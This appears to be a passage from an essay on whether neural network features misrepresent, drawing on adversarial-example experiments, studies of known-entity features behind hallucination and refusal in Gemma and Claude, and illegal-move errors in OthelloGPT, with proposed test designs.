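E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ > 0,

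where δ is the change and E is the average over pictures. A measure of ear shape might average 0.8, and small changes might lower it by at most 0.1, which leaves 0.7. A measure of some fine texture might average 0.3 and drop by as much as 0.5, to −0.2. Both help with ordinary pictures, but an adversary can turn the texture against the classifier. Standard training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, so it has no reason to prefer ear shape when the texture is equally predictive.

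Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in four steps.

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a wrong target label, say "cat".
2. Change the picture slightly until an ordinary trained classifier calls it a cat.
3. Store the changed picture with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on a whole set of such pictures, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

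If the changes were meaningless noise, the new classifier should do little better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten classes. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
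| Changed pictures, target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, a classifier might learn a little from visible shapes, because the changes could make a dog look slightly more like a cat. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found a small effect. The last row is stronger evidence because every dog in it has the same wrong label. Learning from visible shapes would train the classifier to label dogs as cats and lower its test score, yet it reached 43.7%. It must have learned from something that the changes added and that real cats also have.

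When the original classifier calls the changed dog a cat, one of its features may therefore be correctly detecting a texture. That texture is good evidence of a cat in ordinary photographs, but here someone planted it. As with the photographer's name, whether the feature is wrong depends on the disputed question of what fixes its content. If the feature represents cats, because training kept it for firing on cats, it misrepresents the dog. If it represents the texture, it is correct and only the label is wrong.

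The experiment doesn't settle this, because it measures the accuracy of whole classifiers. It doesn't determine what any one unit represents, and it doesn't suppress a unit's firing. Undoing the change to the pixels would restore the label "dog", but both readings predict that result, because undoing the change also removes the pattern. The experiment does provide good evidence for the rival reading, which a researcher would have to rule out.

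Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples work differently. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit useful patterns, and nobody could train a good classifier on them. For these examples, the argument that the feature detected something real is much weaker, and a misfire is more plausible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes interference as another cause. If a small change to an image of a dog activates the cat direction only because that direction overlaps with others, the activation is interference and is probably best judged an error, like the activation for the lorry with a ladder.

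In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that these patterns help to predict the labels of natural pictures and are more than noise in one training set. He also cites experiments in which people guessed, well above chance for most of the images, which label a computer would give to an adversarial picture. This doesn't show that people perceive the pattern as the network does, because guessing a computer's label is easier than seeing the labelled object in the picture. A predictive pattern may still be an artefact of how networks process pictures, rather than a product of anything in the scene.

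A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates a bright light, although the streak is not itself an object in front of the camera. Someone can correctly use the streak to infer where the sun was, but would be mistaken to take it for a searchlight beam. If the patterns are like this, a feature's content could be either a property of the animal or merely a mark that animals of that kind leave in the network's processing, and whether the feature misrepresents depends on which it is.

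Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs of network on the relabelled pictures with fixed targets. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. The patterns therefore can't be peculiar to one network, but they could still be an artefact common to many, just as lens flare is common to many makes of camera.

### Features for known names

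When asked about people they have no information on, language models sometimes invent facts and sometimes decline to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that affect which of these a model does. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

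Researchers scored each latent in a set of sparse autoencoders by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones. They ranked the latents by their lowest score across four types of entity and kept the top ones. The best "known" latent activated on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown" latent activated on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the activations while the chat version of the smaller model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown latent made it decline almost every time, and strengthening the known latent made it decline slightly less often. They also strengthened ten random latents for comparison. Removing the unknown direction from all the weights that could write to it greatly reduced refusals. For example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson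 Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer once they strengthened the known latent.

The effect probably works through certain attention heads, components that copy information from one position in a text to another. These heads normally fetch facts from the position of the name. Strengthening the unknown latent reduced their attention to the name, even when the model had learned facts about the person. The effects on refusal were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

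This is good evidence about how the model uses the latent, but weaker evidence of misrepresentation, because the experimenters supplied the false "known" signal for Wilson Brown. The result shows that such a signal would lead to an invented answer, but not how many ordinary inventions begin that way. The intervention was also very strong, at about twice the length of the model's entire activation vector in that layer. A different latent, associated with text about undisclosed information, varied with mistakes the model made without intervention. It separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a correlation, so it can't show that the latent caused the mistakes.

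A 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a natural case. The study is the companion to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which traces computations through a "replacement model" that approximates parts of the original model with more interpretable ones. When asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

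The tracing suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for known entities and known answers suppress them. Karpathy's name activated several of these "known" features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's name did. When the researchers substantially suppressed these "known" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. Activating the same "known" features on the question about Batson made the model invent a paper.

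Of the vision and language cases, this one comes closest to meeting all five conditions. The features fired without any intervention, later features responded as they do to a known answer, and suppressing the firing replaced a false answer with an admission of ignorance. The results also agree with those of Ferrando and colleagues on a different company's model. But the correction doesn't by itself show that the firing was wrong. Suppressing the "known answer" features also sometimes made the model use words suggesting uncertainty when asked about Michael Jordan's sport, where the firing was correct. If turning these features down generally makes the model hesitate, it would have hesitated on the Karpathy question whether or not the firing was wrong. The mechanism also had gaps. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the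 interventions had to be large compared with the features' ordinary activations.

Whether the mismatch condition is met depends on what the features represent. If they represent that the model can answer the question, they misrepresented the question about Karpathy's papers. If they represent that a name is familiar, they were right, and the mistake was to treat familiarity as a reason to answer. The method of sorting entities in Gemma can't separate these two readings, because a model usually knows facts about the names that appear often in its training data. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the known-entity latents fired less on them. This result doesn't separate the readings either, because the titles should be unfamiliar to the models and the models should also lack facts about the songs.

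Questions that separate familiarity from having an answer would help.

| Question | Predicted if the content is "can answer" | Predicted if the content is "familiar name" |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | fires | fires |
| A paper by Karpathy, when the model can recall none | silent | fires |
| Wilson Brown's sport, stated earlier in the prompt | fires | silent |
| Wilson Brown's sport, not stated | silent | silent |

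A researcher would use many names and leave out the original Karpathy question. If a feature generally fits the "can answer" column, it fired wrongly on that question. If it fits the other column, it fired correctly and later layers misused the signal. Features in the group might well give different results, since some respond to entities and others to answers.

### Illegal moves and the decoded board

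In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move places a disc on an empty square and traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The moves played so far determine the whole board, so its true state is not in dispute.

OthelloGPT is a small language model that learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, without receiving a picture of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that its top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on computer-generated games and 5.17% of the time after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A version trained on a skewed set of games predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on sequences left out of its training, so memorising games can't explain the result.

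Researchers can decode the colour of each square from the model's activations. Nanda and colleagues edited this internal record so that it differed from the true board, and the model's predicted moves changed. Suppose a researcher changes one disc in the record from "yours" to "mine". If the model then favours a move that is legal on the altered board but not on the real one, the wrong record explains the wrong move. Reversing the edit should restore the original preference. A rival label such as "this square is a good place to play" doesn't easily explain this result, because under the rules of Othello, changing one disc affects which moves are legal elsewhere.

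On the decoder-based definition that Onoo and colleagues use, an edited state can misrepresent the game whatever its origin, though some would deny this because the game never produced that state. An edit shows that a wrong record would cause an illegal move, but the model's own illegal moves could have other causes. Strengthening the "known" latent in Gemma has the same limitation.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, examined these moves in a version trained on 20 million computer-generated games. The total probability the model gave to illegal moves stayed low but rose during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. This total can be far higher than the 0.01% error rate because an illegal move can have some probability without being the model's first choice. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds, each of which would have a different explanation if the internal record were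 at fault.

| Illegal move | Error in the record that could explain it |
|---|---|
| On an occupied square | The square is recorded as empty |
| On an empty square, trapping nothing | A nearby disc has the wrong colour, or a gap is recorded as a disc |
| Legal only for the other player | "Mine" and "yours" are reversed |

Cao and colleagues found directions that accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds of illegal move from one another. They also found that the size of the change in activations from one move to the next could help detect violations without labelled examples. This measure scored about 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and the best sparse autoencoder raised the score to about 0.75. So the activations carry information about whether a move breaks the rules. But Cao and colleagues define violations by the true board, and in their main analysis they don't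 test whether the illegal moves would be legal on the decoded board. They leave causal tests to later work.

A model might also make an illegal move because it misapplies the rules to a correct record of the board. Earlier researchers, whose results Cao and colleagues summarise, found neurons in OthelloGPT's later layers that check whether a move traps a line of discs. If one of these failed, the model could choose an illegal move even with every square recorded correctly. Something similar may happen in chess. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) counted a language model's errors about where the pieces stood separately from its illegal sequences of moves. Training the model to write commentary substantially reduced the errors about the board, but additional training on boards laid out in text characters made illegal sequences more frequent than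 in the original model. The study graded the model's text, not its activations, so it can't show what the model recorded internally.

It is less clear that the record guides the moves at all in the version trained on championship games. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues found this model could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. So a decoded board may be accurate but a poor guide to what the model will do.

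A direct test would start by collecting mistakes, where the model's top choice is an illegal move. At an error rate of 0.01%, finding 1,000 of them takes about 10 million predictions, or roughly 170,000 games, which a computer can generate easily. The researcher would then decode the board before each mistake, using a probe trained on other games.

| Decoded board | Illegal moves | Legal on the decoded board |
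|---|---|---|
| Matches the true board | 400 | 0 |
| Differs from the true board | 600 | 450 |

The 0 is guaranteed, because a move that is illegal on the true board is illegal on an identical one. For the 600 other cases, she needs to know how often a wrong board would make the move legal by chance. She can estimate this by changing the same number of squares at random on each true board and checking whether the move becomes legal. If only 60 of the 600 moves do, the 450 are far more than chance would produce.

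The probe might have misread the activations, so she should also edit the model's record to match the true board in each of the 450 cases. If the model's top move then changes from illegal to legal in 400 of them, and random edits of the same size rarely have this effect, misrepresented squares caused those 400 mistakes. In the other 50, the probe may have misread the record, or something else in the model may also have favored the illegal move. The separate 400 mistakes in which the probe decoded the board correctly would need a different explanation, perhaps in the neurons that apply the rules.
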